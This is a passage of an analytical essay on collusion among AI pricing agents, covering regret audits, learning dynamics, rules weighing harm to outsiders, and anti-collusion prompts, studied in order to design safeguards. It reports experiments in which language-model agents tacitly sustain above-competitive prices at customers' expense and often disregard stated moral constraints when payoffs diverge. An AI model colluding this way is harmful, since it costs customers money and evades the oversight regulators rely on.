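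Regulators would therefore still have to investigate costs, much as they do in ordinary competition cases. Some sellers who are merely bad at pricing would also fail the test. As Hartline points out, a seller that deliberately leads prices upwards can look the same as one that overcharges out of ignorance. This seems acceptable for large firms that can buy better software, but a small shop that has never run a pricing experiment would have more reason to complain.

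### High prices without threats

Not testing for motive is also the audit's main advantage, because sellers can reach high prices without threatening anyone. The leader who charged 4.29 was a mild example. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a much stronger one in a market where the products are identical, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and buyers will pay up to 1. Competition there pushes the price almost to zero.

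One seller uses a program with no swap regret. The second seller draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever happens. It can choose a distribution in which its price exceeds any level p, from about 0.37 up to nearly 1, with probability 0.37/p. The learning program then earns about 0.37 on average from any price in that range, because a higher price wins proportionally less often. Adding a small extra chance of a price near the top leads the program to charge about 0.98. The second seller usually charges less than this and wins the customer, but it also earns about 0.37 on average. Customers pay about 0.74, roughly three-quarters of the monopoly price.

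Neither seller could gain noticeably by switching to another program, even one that makes threats. A rule against retaliation would not prohibit what either seller does, because the fixed seller ignores its rival and the learning program only maximizes its profit given the prices it faces. A ban on using rivals' prices would not affect the fixed seller either.

The regret audit would work if it covered both sellers. The fixed seller could have charged about 0.97 in every round and won nearly every customer, so its regret is around 0.6 a round. Hartline and colleagues make the more general point that two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while prices stay above the competitive level. The leader in the seller game is harder to catch because its regret at 4.29 is only 0.14, less than half a percent of its profit, which a realistic audit would probably miss.

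High prices can also come from mistakes in learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza studied simple learning programs that keep one payoff estimate for each action and remember nothing about their opponents. While two such programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, each estimates that cooperation yields about 2. Occasionally one tries defecting and gets 3, so it switches, and the other soon does too. Defection now yields only 1, and its estimate falls quickly because both programs use it constantly. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimate for it stays near 2. The estimate for defection soon falls below that, and both programs return to cooperating at nearly the same time.

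Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and they prove that it can sustain high prices as well as cooperation. It disappears if a program updates all its estimates at the same speed, for instance when it also learns what the actions it didn't take would have earned. A marketplace could make prices more competitive by giving sellers that information, without banning anything. In the dilemma, the same change would leave both programs defecting, so here too, preventing collusion also prevents cooperation.

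Cho and Williams tried to remove every ordinary route to collusion, but their two sellers still reached cartel prices. The sellers care only about the current round, do not communicate, and face the same kind of demand as in the seller game. Each keeps estimating how its rival's price changes with its own. A seller that believes its rival will charge 4 whatever it does earns the most by charging 4. If it believes its rival will match its price p exactly, it expects to sell 12 − p units, and the most profitable price is 6, the cartel price.

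Small random changes usually move the two prices independently, and the sellers stay near 4. Occasionally the prices happen to rise together for a while. Each seller takes this as evidence that the other is following it, so it raises its price further, which the other takes as more evidence. Prices climb rapidly to about the cartel level. There they stop rising together, the belief fades, and the sellers undercut each other until they are back near the competitive price. These episodes recur, but less often when there are more sellers.

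To an investigator, such a market would look like a cartel that periodically breaks down into a price war, although neither seller can punish the other. Calvano and colleagues could rule out this explanation for their own programs because they forced a price cut and watched the response, but a regulator with only a chart of past prices could not. An audit might also miss the problem if the episodes were short. If the sellers charged 6 in one round out of twenty and 4 in the rest, their average regret would be about 0.23, or 0.7% of profit.

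### When some sellers leave the arrangement

Regulators may not need to apply the rule to every seller. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens when AI agents are keeping prices high and one firm goes back to setting its prices by hand. It models the human as a no-regret player, meaning one who does at least as well over time as any single fixed price would have done. In the model, the cheapest of N sellers wins every customer, the monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is close to 0.

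If a typical seller leaves, meaning one that was earning no more than the median, the average price falls to roughly (ln N + 1)/N or lower. The N sellers share at most 1 in profit, so a typical seller earns at most about 1/N. If the agents' arrangement was stable, that seller can't earn more by leaving and charging a fixed price p, which would win whenever all the others charged more. So the others can all charge more than p in at most about a fraction 1/(Np) of rounds. Adding up this limit over all prices p gives the bound of (ln N + 1)/N on the average price.

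| Sellers in the market | Price after one typical seller leaves | Sellers who leave | Highest possible price, whatever the others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.001 |

The last two columns give a separate result. If M sellers leave, the price can be no higher than M/eᴹ⁻¹, whichever sellers they are and however the rest behave. A few independent sellers can therefore protect customers even in a very large market. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate their audits on less profitable sellers, rather than on the more profitable ones, where one would normally look for a cartel.

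The result for a single departure has two exceptions. If the most profitable seller leaves, the price can stay close to 1, because the agents may have been punishing one another but not that seller. With any number of sellers, the price can also stay close to 1 if the remaining agents notice the departure and agree on a new arrangement that accounts for it. Language-model agents seem quite capable of noticing that a rival has changed its behaviour, so I put more weight on the results for several departures than on the result for one.

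In some of these markets, retaliation brings the price down. In the simplest arrangement, every agent charges 1 until someone charges less, and then charges 0 forever. If a human undercuts the agents, they drop their price to 0 and customers get the product for free. If a law barred the agents from retaliating, the human would charge just under 1 and keep the whole market.

### Can an unbound rival exploit a bound seller?

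A seller that has to pass a regret audit must always stay close to its best response, which protects it well against an unbound rival. If the rival charges 6, the bound seller charges 4.5 and earns 40.5, while the rival earns 27. If the rival leads with 4.29, its Stackelberg price, it earns 32.14 and the bound seller earns 33.15. Hartline reviews a proof that, in games with a finite list of moves and known payoffs, nobody can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. In the seller game, the rival's freedom from the audit is therefore worth at most about 0.14 a round, though a slow learner may give away more at first.

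Learners that meet only the simpler standard are easier to manipulate. Hartline describes a game in which the leader spends the first half making one of the learner's moves look good, then changes its own move to exploit that choice. The learner keeps playing the old move for a long time because that move still has the highest running total. The leader averages about 1 point a round, compared with 0 in the Stackelberg outcome. A learner with no swap regret keeps a separate record for each of its moves, so it drops the bad one sooner. This is another reason for auditors to require the stricter standard.

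Neither standard protects a seller from a rival willing to lose money to hurt it. If the rival charges 3, the bound seller's best response is 3.75, which earns it about 28 instead of the usual 32. No seller could earn more against that price, but the bound seller is not allowed to charge less than 3.75 to make the rival stop. Like any agent that can withdraw cooperation but not add punishment, it might miss a chance to deter the attack. Existing law on predatory pricing would have to deal with such attacks.

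A seller bound by a price freeze can still earn slightly more than it would from ordinary competition if it anticipates its rival's response. It has to hold its price while its rival remains free to respond, which puts it in the leader's position. Its best price is then 4.29, and its unbound rival earns more still. The freeze looks more dangerous because a seller that doesn't plan ahead could be stuck at 6 when its rival cuts to 4.5. It would then earn 27 a round until the freeze ends, less than the 32 from ordinary competition.

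## Can an agent cooperate only when outsiders are not harmed?

Rules about prices protect customers, but they apply only in markets and need a regulator to decide which prices are suspicious. An alternative is externality-sensitive cooperation, in which an agent is built to reciprocate only when the arrangement does not harm outsiders too much. The same rule would apply to prices, fishing quotas and shared databases.

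### The rule and its weight

Suppose the parties to an arrangement together gain G per round compared with not cooperating, and outsiders lose L. The agent reciprocates if

G > w × L,

where w is the weight it gives to outsiders' losses. At a weight of 1, a point lost by an outsider counts as much as a point gained by a party. At 0, the agent ignores outsiders.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation gains the players 2 (G) and outsiders lose nothing (L = 0), so the agent cooperates whatever weight it gives to outsiders' losses. In the seller game, when the sellers raise the price from the competitive level of 4 to the cartel level of 6, they gain 8 and customers lose 28, so the agent refuses at any weight above 8/28, or about 0.29. An agent that cares a third as much about customers as about sellers would therefore still refuse to join the cartel.

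Smaller overcharges are harder to rule out:

| Arrangement | Parties' joint gain | Outsiders' loss | Agent refuses if its weight is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, both cooperate | 2 | 0 | never refuses |
| Both sellers charge 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.75 | 0.45 |
| Both sellers charge 5 | 6 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Both sellers charge 6 | 8 | 28 | 0.29 |

Just above the competitive price, the sellers gain about half of what customers lose. As the price rises, lost sales offset more of that gain, so it becomes smaller relative to the customers' loss. An agent with a weight of 0.3 would therefore refuse a price of 6 but accept 5.88, which hardly helps customers. If it judged each further increase separately, it would stop at about 4.94.

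An agent needs a weight of at least 0.5 to refuse every overcharge in this game, because when one seller raises its price, half of the sales it loses go to the other. If the sellers competed more closely, that share and the required weight would both be higher. With two identical sellers, though, a weight of 1 is always enough, because customers lose more from a joint overcharge than the sellers gain.

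### Refusing a cartel without being exploited

Limiting punishment in this way does little to expose the agent to exploitation. In a dilemma that harms no outsiders, it can still play tit-for-tat. In a market, it refuses to collude by making a best response, so it is as well protected as a seller that must pass a regret audit. It earns at least the competitive payoff of 32 unless its rival charges less than 4.

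The agent gives up the extra 4 a round that it could have earned in a stable cartel. It isn't exploited, but its owner might prefer a less scrupulous agent. Tewolde and colleagues point out that moral instructions and moral training depend on users or developers who want to apply them.

Concern for outsiders can also give partners a new way to exploit an agent. Suppose each act of cooperation in the dilemma also gives outsiders 3 points. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 points a round by cooperating and 1 by withdrawing, but outsiders lose 3 if it withdraws. An agent that gave outsiders' points a weight of 0.5 would count their loss as 1.5, which is more than the 1 point it would gain, so it would keep cooperating. A partner who understood this could exploit the agent indefinitely.

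To avoid this, the agent should use the weight only to decide which arrangements to join, and should always be free to leave, even though leaving will sometimes make outsiders worse off.

### Measuring the harm

The agent needs an estimate of L. When demand follows a straight line, as in the seller game, customers' loss equals the price increase times the average of sales before and after it. A firm's own agent has one advantage over a regulator in estimating L, because it usually knows the firm's costs.

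The agent also has to know what the price would be without cooperation. If both sellers have charged 6 for years, an agent that treats 6 as normal won't count keeping the price there as harm. An agent that knows how sales respond to prices can work down through successive best responses until it gets close to 4. But to learn how sales respond, it has to try different prices, as a seller must do to pass a regret audit.

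With a higher weight, the agent can underestimate the harm to outsiders by more and still refuse the cartel price. At a weight of 0.5, it refuses if it estimates the customers' loss at more than 16, so it can miss about 40% of the harm and still decide correctly. At a weight of 1, it can miss about 70%. But a higher weight also means that a smaller imagined harm can stop the agent from cooperating when no one would be hurt. In the dilemma, an agent with a weight of 1 refuses to cooperate if it wrongly thinks outsiders lose 2 points, compared with 4 points at a weight of 0.5.

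A limit on fishing can look exactly like a cartel at first. Suppose two fishing firms have no costs and face the same total demand as the two sellers. Without a limit, they catch 16 units this year and sell them at 4. The fish stock then shrinks, so they can catch only 10 units a year after that, which sell at 7. If they agree on a quota of 12 units a year, the stock survives and the price is 6 every year.

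| | Price without quota | Price with quota | Effect of the quota on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 6 | lose 28 |
| Each later year | 7 | 6 | gain 11 |

An agent that looked only at the first year would see the same gain of 8 and loss of 28 as in the cartel, and at a weight of 0.5 it would refuse. But buyers are better off in total by the fourth year, if they value later years about as much as the first. The agent therefore has to consider several years and compare the quota with what would otherwise happen to the stock, rather than with today's price.

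The agent's decision then depends on a forecast of what would happen to the stock without the quota, and the fishing firms have an interest in exaggerating the danger. If the stock would have stayed healthy anyway, the quota is simply a cartel. The quota may also be tighter than it needs to be. If a catch of 14 units would have saved the stock too, the price could have been 5, and the quota of 12 needlessly costs buyers an extra 13 a year. The agent would still approve it, because even a needlessly tight quota is better than a collapsed stock. A better rule would compare each proposal with the least harmful arrangement that achieves the same purpose.

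Someone also has to decide who counts as an outsider. Few people would want an agent to refuse a truce like those in the trenches of the First World War because the high commands objected. When two firms jointly develop a better product, a competitor loses sales while customers gain. An agent that counted only the losses would refuse much ordinary progress, so L has to be the net effect on all outsiders.

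### Hiding the harm

A partner who wants to collude can hide the harm to customers without lying, by showing the agent a table of the two sellers' profits at prices of 4 and 6 that leaves customers out. That table is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that knew nothing else would cooperate. The same omission can happen by accident inside a firm if one program forecasts demand and another sets prices without knowing what customers lose.

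An agent that knows about the harm may still act against its principles. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The agents often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoffs. Refusing to join a cartel costs a seller money, and the seller could easily misestimate L in its own favor.

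Developers who tune their agents for profit could make this worse. In Tian's experiment, the model that rewrote the sellers' guidance was told not to use it to pass secrets, but collusion still became steadier. Tian did not give the sellers a rule about harm, so the experiment can't show whether one would have survived the rewriting. Such a rule would be safer in a part of the instructions that the rewriting model cannot edit.

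### How people treat bystanders

Language models learn largely from human writing and feedback, so they might pick up human attitudes to bystanders, but those attitudes would be a poor substitute for the rule.

Some evidence is encouraging. In *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating harmed an outsider, with colluding sellers as the model case. The harm made people significantly less willing to cooperate with a cooperative partner. They found that only guilt could explain the results, and that guilt was strongest when the players gained at the outsider's expense. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) found that such harm reduced cooperation particularly among guilt-averse women.

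However, the effect is not reliable. In an earlier experiment, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2011, *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma. An Experiment*) found that harm to a third participant made no difference to cooperation on its own. When they accounted for what players expected of each other, harm was associated with more cooperation.

Harm to outsiders can even strengthen a conspiracy over time. In *Conspiracy Against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) had 120 Norwegian students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. The players earned 40 each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. In one version, every defection also sent 25 to a student organization that served the whole university. Compared with mutual defection, mutual cooperation gained the pair 30 and cost the organization 50, so an agent following the rule would refuse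 to cooperate if it gave the organization's loss a weight above 0.6.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | No harm to outsiders | Cooperation costs the student organization |
|---|---|---|
| First partner | 44% | 23% |
| All partners | 37% | 48% |

The students were at first more reluctant to cooperate at the organization's expense, but became more willing with experience. The overall difference in cooperation, 11 percentage points, is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be chance. The drop with the first partner is much clearer.

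Johnsen and Kvaløy's explanation is that people expect less cooperation when it harms outsiders, so a partner who cooperates anyway seems especially loyal. They compare this to real cartels, quoting a member of an animal-feed price-fixing group who was caught on tape saying, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." If agents behaved similarly, a short test would overstate how much they avoid harming outsiders.

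People also hold back from cooperation that would help bystanders. Engel and Rockenbach (2009), in *We Are Not Alone*, studied groups whose contributions to a shared pool harmed bystanders, benefited them or left them unaffected. Both harms and benefits reduced contributions when the contributors risked ending up worse off than the bystanders. The conference version adds that these effects almost disappeared when the group had no explicit norm about how much to give. An agent that copied this behaviour would turn down some arrangements that help everyone because outsiders would gain more than it would.

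### Why kindness to the other players is not enough

An agent can be generous to everyone it deals with and still join a cartel, because the other players in a price-setting game are sellers. A seller that chooses its price by asking what would happen if every seller charged the same price will choose 6, the cartel price.

Economists use the name *homo moralis* for an agent that mixes this question with self-interest. Suppose a seller gives the question a weight of κ and expects its rival to charge r. It then chooses p to maximise

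(1 − κ) × p(12 − 2p + r) + κ × p(12 − p).

If both sellers do this, they charge 12/(3 − κ), so their customers pay more as the sellers give more weight to this moral question. The price is 4 when κ is 0, 4.8 when κ is 0.5, and 6 when κ is 1.

An agent that maximises the players' total payoff has the same flaw. The two sellers earn 72 together at the cartel price and 64 at the competitive price, so the agent chooses the cartel. If it also counts the customers' loss of 28, the cartel's total falls to 44 and the agent chooses to compete.

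Researchers have trained language models on both kinds of morality, usually without counting outsiders. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with two billion parameters, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that earn rewards. One version was rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs. Another lost 3 points whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated, and otherwise received nothing.

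The model trained on the sum learned to cooperate almost regardless of what its opponent had done, so a selfish opponent could exploit it. It also cooperated in a game where defection would have produced a higher total, so it seems to have learned to cooperate by default rather than to maximize the total.

The model trained on the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator and mostly defected after its opponent did. In a dilemma, this is useful reciprocity. Among sellers, though, a rule against defecting on a cooperator means never undercutting a loyal cartel member, so this kind of training could make a cartel more stable.

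In principle, the fix is to subtract w times the outsiders' loss from the agent's reward. Tennant and colleagues note that even their reward based on total payoffs requires the agent to know, or reliably estimate, what both players received. Counting outsiders' losses would also require data on people who take no part in the game.

More altruistic models do not solve this problem by themselves. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, had 225 agents choose where to live in a simulated city. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 consistently put the group's total satisfaction ahead of their own. But that total included only the agents in the simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat anyone outside it.

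### One agent in a dilemma and a market

One study tested the same trained agents in both a prisoner's dilemma and a pricing game. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of the dilemma. The examples in one version showed how to maximise one's own payoff, while those in the other showed the choices of *homo moralis*, which here gives equal weight to self-interest and to what would happen if the other player did the same.

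In their dilemma, one player moved first and the other responded. In the pricing game, two copies of an agent set prices for 300 rounds. Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues had used the same market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the cartel price is about 1.92. The agents received either the profit instructions or the exploration instructions from Fish and colleagues' experiment.

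| | GPT-4o without extra training | Selfish training | Moral training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other player cooperates | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other player defects | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Average final price, profit instructions | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Average final price, exploration instructions | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

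Moral training seemed at first to produce the desired combination. The trained agent cooperated with cooperators, withdrew after defections, and charged the lowest prices. An agent that was only described as moral in its instructions did less well. It cooperated often, but its choices depended little on the payoffs.

The low prices do not seem to come from moral concern for customers, though. The formula behind the training examples counts only the agent's own payoff. In this market, it implies a single-round price of about 1.71 under either set of instructions, and the moral agents charged less than that under both.

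Lu and colleagues suggest that prices below the competitive level fit a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. This seems doubtful, because a seller would earn more if everyone charged 1.47 rather than 1.44, and more still at 1.71.

Training of either kind may have made GPT-4o less likely to overcharge. Under the profit instructions, selfish training lowered the price by 0.11 and moral training by 0.20, so more than half of the drop after moral training might not be due to its moral content. With three runs per condition, some of the remaining difference could be chance. The moral agents still charged well above the competitive price when their instructions stressed profit.

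When a moral agent faced a selfish one under those instructions, it tended to settle on a price and hardly change it. It charged 1.68 on average, and the selfish agent charged 1.66. At those prices the moral agent would earn about 28.5 a round and its rival about 30.5, compared with about 22.3 each under ordinary competition. The moral agent's steady pricing helped its rival, but both sellers gained at their customers' expense.

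Lu and colleagues' experiment is therefore only a partial test of whether agents can limit cooperation to cases where outsiders are not harmed. The agents played a single-round dilemma, and they got no information in training or in the pricing instructions about what customers would lose. The experiment can't show whether an agent would refuse to join a profitable cartel because of the harm, yet still reciprocate where nobody else loses.

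It is also unclear how far moral training on games carries over to other situations. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the work of Tennant and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues is limited to particular games, and that Tennant and colleagues' training and test games were too similar to prove that the lessons generalize. One of the Tennant group's own checks supports this caution, because the model's behaviour changed when they swapped the meanings of the two action labels used in training, so some of what it had learned was tied to those labels.

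*Pedagogical Games* provides better evidence of transfer. Training a model only on numerical games with moral rewards reduced its harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%. This worked when the model trained on repeated public goods games of suitable difficulty, but not when it trained on reciprocity between two players. Learning to reciprocate with one partner may therefore be a poor way to learn concern for anyone else.

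A more direct test would measure the weight an agent puts on outsiders' losses. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* argues that published principles do not show how an AI system trades them off against payoffs, and recommends testing behaviour in games, including prisoner's dilemmas and repeated markets with two sellers. A tester could give an agent the sellers' profits at 4 and 6 and vary the stated loss to outsiders. The sellers' joint gain is 8, so if the agent cooperates when the loss is below 16 and refuses when it is higher, its weight is about 0.5.

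The tester could then put the same agent in a market without stating the loss, for long enough to see whether its reluctance wears off as the students' did. If the agent refuses to cause the harm when it is stated but still charges 6 in the market, it may have failed to work out what customers lose, or it may have found a reason to ignore them. Telling it the customers' actual loss and running the market again would help show which.

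## Can reciprocity be allowed in some settings and forbidden in others?

Context-restricted reciprocity allows an agent to reciprocate in some kinds of interaction, such as working with teammates or sharing a resource, but not when it sets prices or bids in an auction. The agent only has to know what kind of interaction it is in. This is simpler than weighing harm to outsiders, which requires the agent to estimate that harm for every new arrangement, and its partners can mislead it.

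Suppose two firms meet every round in both the prisoner's dilemma and the seller game. A restricted agent plays tit-for-tat in the dilemma and makes its best response in the seller game. If both firms use the same kind of agent, the results are:

| Where the agents reciprocate | Each firm earns per round | Customers lose per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33 | 0 |
| Only in the dilemma | 34 | 0 |
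| In both games | 38 | 28 |

The restriction keeps the useful cooperation and costs each firm only its gain from the cartel. This works only if agents obey the restriction, someone can tell the settings apart, and threats made in one setting don't carry over to the other.

### How competition law sorts agreements

American competition law already allows some cooperation between competitors and forbids other kinds. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers without asking what effect they had. Lawyers call these agreements naked restraints, because they do nothing except limit competition. Courts judge most other cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", which requires them to examine its actual effects on competition. They also tolerate ancillary restraints, which limit competition but are reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project.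 For example, two shops that build a shared delivery service can generally agree on what the service charges, but not on the prices of the goods it delivers.

An outright ban makes sense when a type of agreement is nearly always harmful, because it avoids the work of examining each case and prevents serious mistakes. Wrongly refusing to cooperate in the dilemma loses the players a total of 2 points, while wrongly joining the cartel in the seller game loses sellers and customers a total of 20. So an agent that counts everyone's points equally and can't tell which game it is in should refuse if it thinks the chance of a cartel is more than one in eleven.

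A restriction on agents could go further than the law does by barring them from reciprocating over prices even if nobody had agreed to anything. It would still need an exception like the one for joint projects, or the agents could not help run the delivery service.

### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest way to restrict a language-model agent is to write the restriction into its instructions. Two pricing studies tested this, with very different results.

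*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reused the two sets of instructions and the market from Fish and colleagues' experiment, where the competitive price was about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model. Garra tested three remedies, with seven 300-round runs of each remedy under each set of instructions.

The first was a warning, added to the instructions, that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalize sustained high prices. Nothing else changed, and no penalties were imposed.

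Another remedy reduced the agents' profits without telling them why. In each round, every agent lost

chance of detection × accumulated damages.

The chance of detection rose with the average overcharge over the last 25 rounds. Accumulated damages shrank by a tenth each round and grew by 15% of the agent's new overcharge, which was its sales times the amount by which its price exceeded the competitive price.

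Garra also tried adding a third seller, which drew a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round and ignored what the others did.

| | Price, profitability wording | Price, exploration wording | Distance from competitive to cartel price, profitability wording | The same, exploration wording | Runs above the competitive price (of 7 for each wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 1.40 | 57% | −17% | 7 and 2 |
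| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 24% | −4% | 6 and 4 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 8% | −9% | 3 and 2 |
| New entrant | 1.33 | 1.29 | −37% | −57% | 0 and 0 |

Under the profitability wording, the warning removed more than half of the overcharge. Under the exploration wording, the agents were already charging less than the competitive price, and the warned agents charged slightly more. Each condition had seven runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

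It is unclear whether the warning made the agents think less about retaliation. Garra counted 1,610 sentences about price wars in the plans of agents with no remedy and 503 in the plans of warned agents, but the first count appears to cover 42 runs and the second 14. That would make the rates nearly the same, at about 38 and 36 per run.

Expected damages worked better because they made high prices unprofitable. Under Garra's formula, two agents that charged the full cartel price would each earn about 33.8 a round but lose about 16.3 of it to expected damages, leaving less than the 22.3 they would earn by competing. However, the chance of detection stays at 2% until the average price exceeds about 1.56. Two agents could charge that price and keep about 25.8 each, so a modest cartel would still be profitable. The regulator in the experiment also knew the exact competitive price, which a real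 regulator would have to estimate.

The new entrant lowered prices the most. Its presence reduced the competitive price for the two agents by only 0.08, to 1.39, but the agents cut their prices by 0.40 under the profitability wording. They could not reward or punish the new seller, because it never responded to them. But they charged less than the new competitive price, so this was not simply a return to competitive pricing. As Garra acknowledges, a regulator would find it much harder to add a real seller to a market than to add a sentence to a prompt.

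Instructions had a far larger effect in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025). Two agents running on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, set prices in a market with the same demand and costs. When their instructions gave them a discount factor of 0.95, they charged 2.31, 57% above the competitive price. When the instructions also told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how, they charged 1.04, 29% below the competitive price and barely above the cost of 1. Both prices are averages of five runs.

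### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is that Keppo and colleagues told their agents directly not to collude, while the warning in Garra's experiment described a risk and left the agents to weigh it against their instruction to maximise profit. As the rounds passed, the profit records of Garra's agents showed no penalty, so they had some reason to discount the warning.

Obeying the warning was also harder. An agent needs a rough estimate of the competitive price to judge whether its own price is suspiciously high, and no one gave the agents that estimate. An agent whose only goal is to avoid collusion can keep cutting its price.

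The models behaved differently even without these additions. The GPT-5-mini agents overcharged by 57%, while the DeepSeek agents in Garra's experiment overcharged by 17% under the profitability wording. When its instructions told it to care only about the current round and did not mention collusion, GPT-5-mini charged 1.05, but such a seller should have charged 1.47. The model therefore seems to cut prices much too far whenever its instructions steer it away from long-term cooperation, which may explain part of the dramatic result. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the model, someone would have to give both prompts to both models.

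Neither experiment tested the agents outside pricing, which is the more important gap for a context restriction. An instruction not to collude is useful here only if the agent still cooperates with teammates. Prices fell almost to cost, which suggests that a short instruction can change much more than its author intended. A simple test would be to give an agent the instruction and have it play both a pricing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

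### Why firms may not add such prompts

Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to add an anti-collusion prompt and that regulators may be unable to verify that they have. Judging by the prices in their experiment, a firm that added the prompt alone would see its profit fall from about 23.9 a round to about 4.3, even if its rival kept charging 2.31. If both added it and charged 1.04, each would earn about 2.2. Without the prompt, both charge 2.31, which is well above the price a cartel would choose, so their 23.9 is only slightly more than the 22.3 from ordinary competition.

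A better prompt would make the agent compete normally rather than give its product away, but the firm would still lose its share of the cartel's gains. At the average prices in Garra's experiment, the warning lowered each agent's profit from about 31.2 to 26.6.

A law could require firms to include a standard warning in their agents' prompts, but firms would still write the rest of the prompt. In Garra's experiment, switching from the profitability wording to the exploration wording lowered the average price by 0.33, more than twice as much as the warning did. Warned agents with the profitability wording charged more than unwarned agents with the exploration wording. A firm could therefore include the warning and offset much of its effect with ordinary business language that regulators would be unlikely to ban.

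### Limiting what agents can see

Regulators could instead change the conditions under which agents set prices. Keppo and colleagues tested several differences between sellers, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
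| One patient agent, one that values only the current round | 1.62 | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 1.78 | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

The difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it, though they took more than twice as long to settle as two identical models.

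Hiding past prices from one agent is the change most relevant to restricting reciprocity by setting, because it can be limited to pricing. A firm could hide rivals' past prices from its agent and still let the agent see whether its teammates were doing their share. Hiding past prices removed about two-thirds of the overcharge with the DeepSeek agents, but only reduced it from 57% to 42% with GPT-5-mini.

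Theory suggests that hiding prices imperfectly won't deter patient sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' model, each seller notices a rival's price cut with some probability ρ, and both return to the competitive price for ever once either has noticed a cut. Applied to the seller game, cheating on a price of 6 does not pay if

4.5 ≤ ρ × 4δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 4.5/(4.5 + 4ρ).

If sellers notice every cut, δ must be at least 0.53, as before. If they notice half of all cuts, it must be at least 0.69. Sellers with a δ of 0.95 can hold the cartel price even if they notice only 6% of cuts.

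The other differences are harder to turn into rules. A regulator could hardly order one firm to care less about the future, or tell competitors which type of software to buy. Adding sellers may also reduce overcharges less than Keppo and colleagues report. They say the overcharge fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five, but they measured both against the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.33 with four sellers and 1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the overcharges were about 23% and 15%.

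### Safety cooperation or a restriction of output?

Even if an agent obeys its rules perfectly, someone has to decide which interactions count as price setting. The fishing quota from the previous section, which protected the stock but also raised the price to 6, shows how hard this can be. An agent allowed to reciprocate over shared resources but not over prices could hold the firms to that quota even if the stock was never in danger, producing the cartel price without anyone setting a price. Banning reciprocity over quantities as well would stop the cartel, but it would also stop a quota needed to protect the stock.

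AI companies are now in a dispute of this kind. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. They argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly than competition would require makes their subscriptions less valuable.

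The companies can describe the situation as a social dilemma. A company that slows development alone loses customers to its rivals, but all the companies and the public might be better off if every company slowed down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

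The subscribers see the same conduct as a restriction of output. In their view, four competitors have agreed to deliver less progress for the same fee, much as a cartel agrees to produce fewer units. Huamani writes that the plaintiffs object only to a collective agreement, not to a company slowing down on its own. But if the situation is a social dilemma, each company has a reason not to slow down alone.

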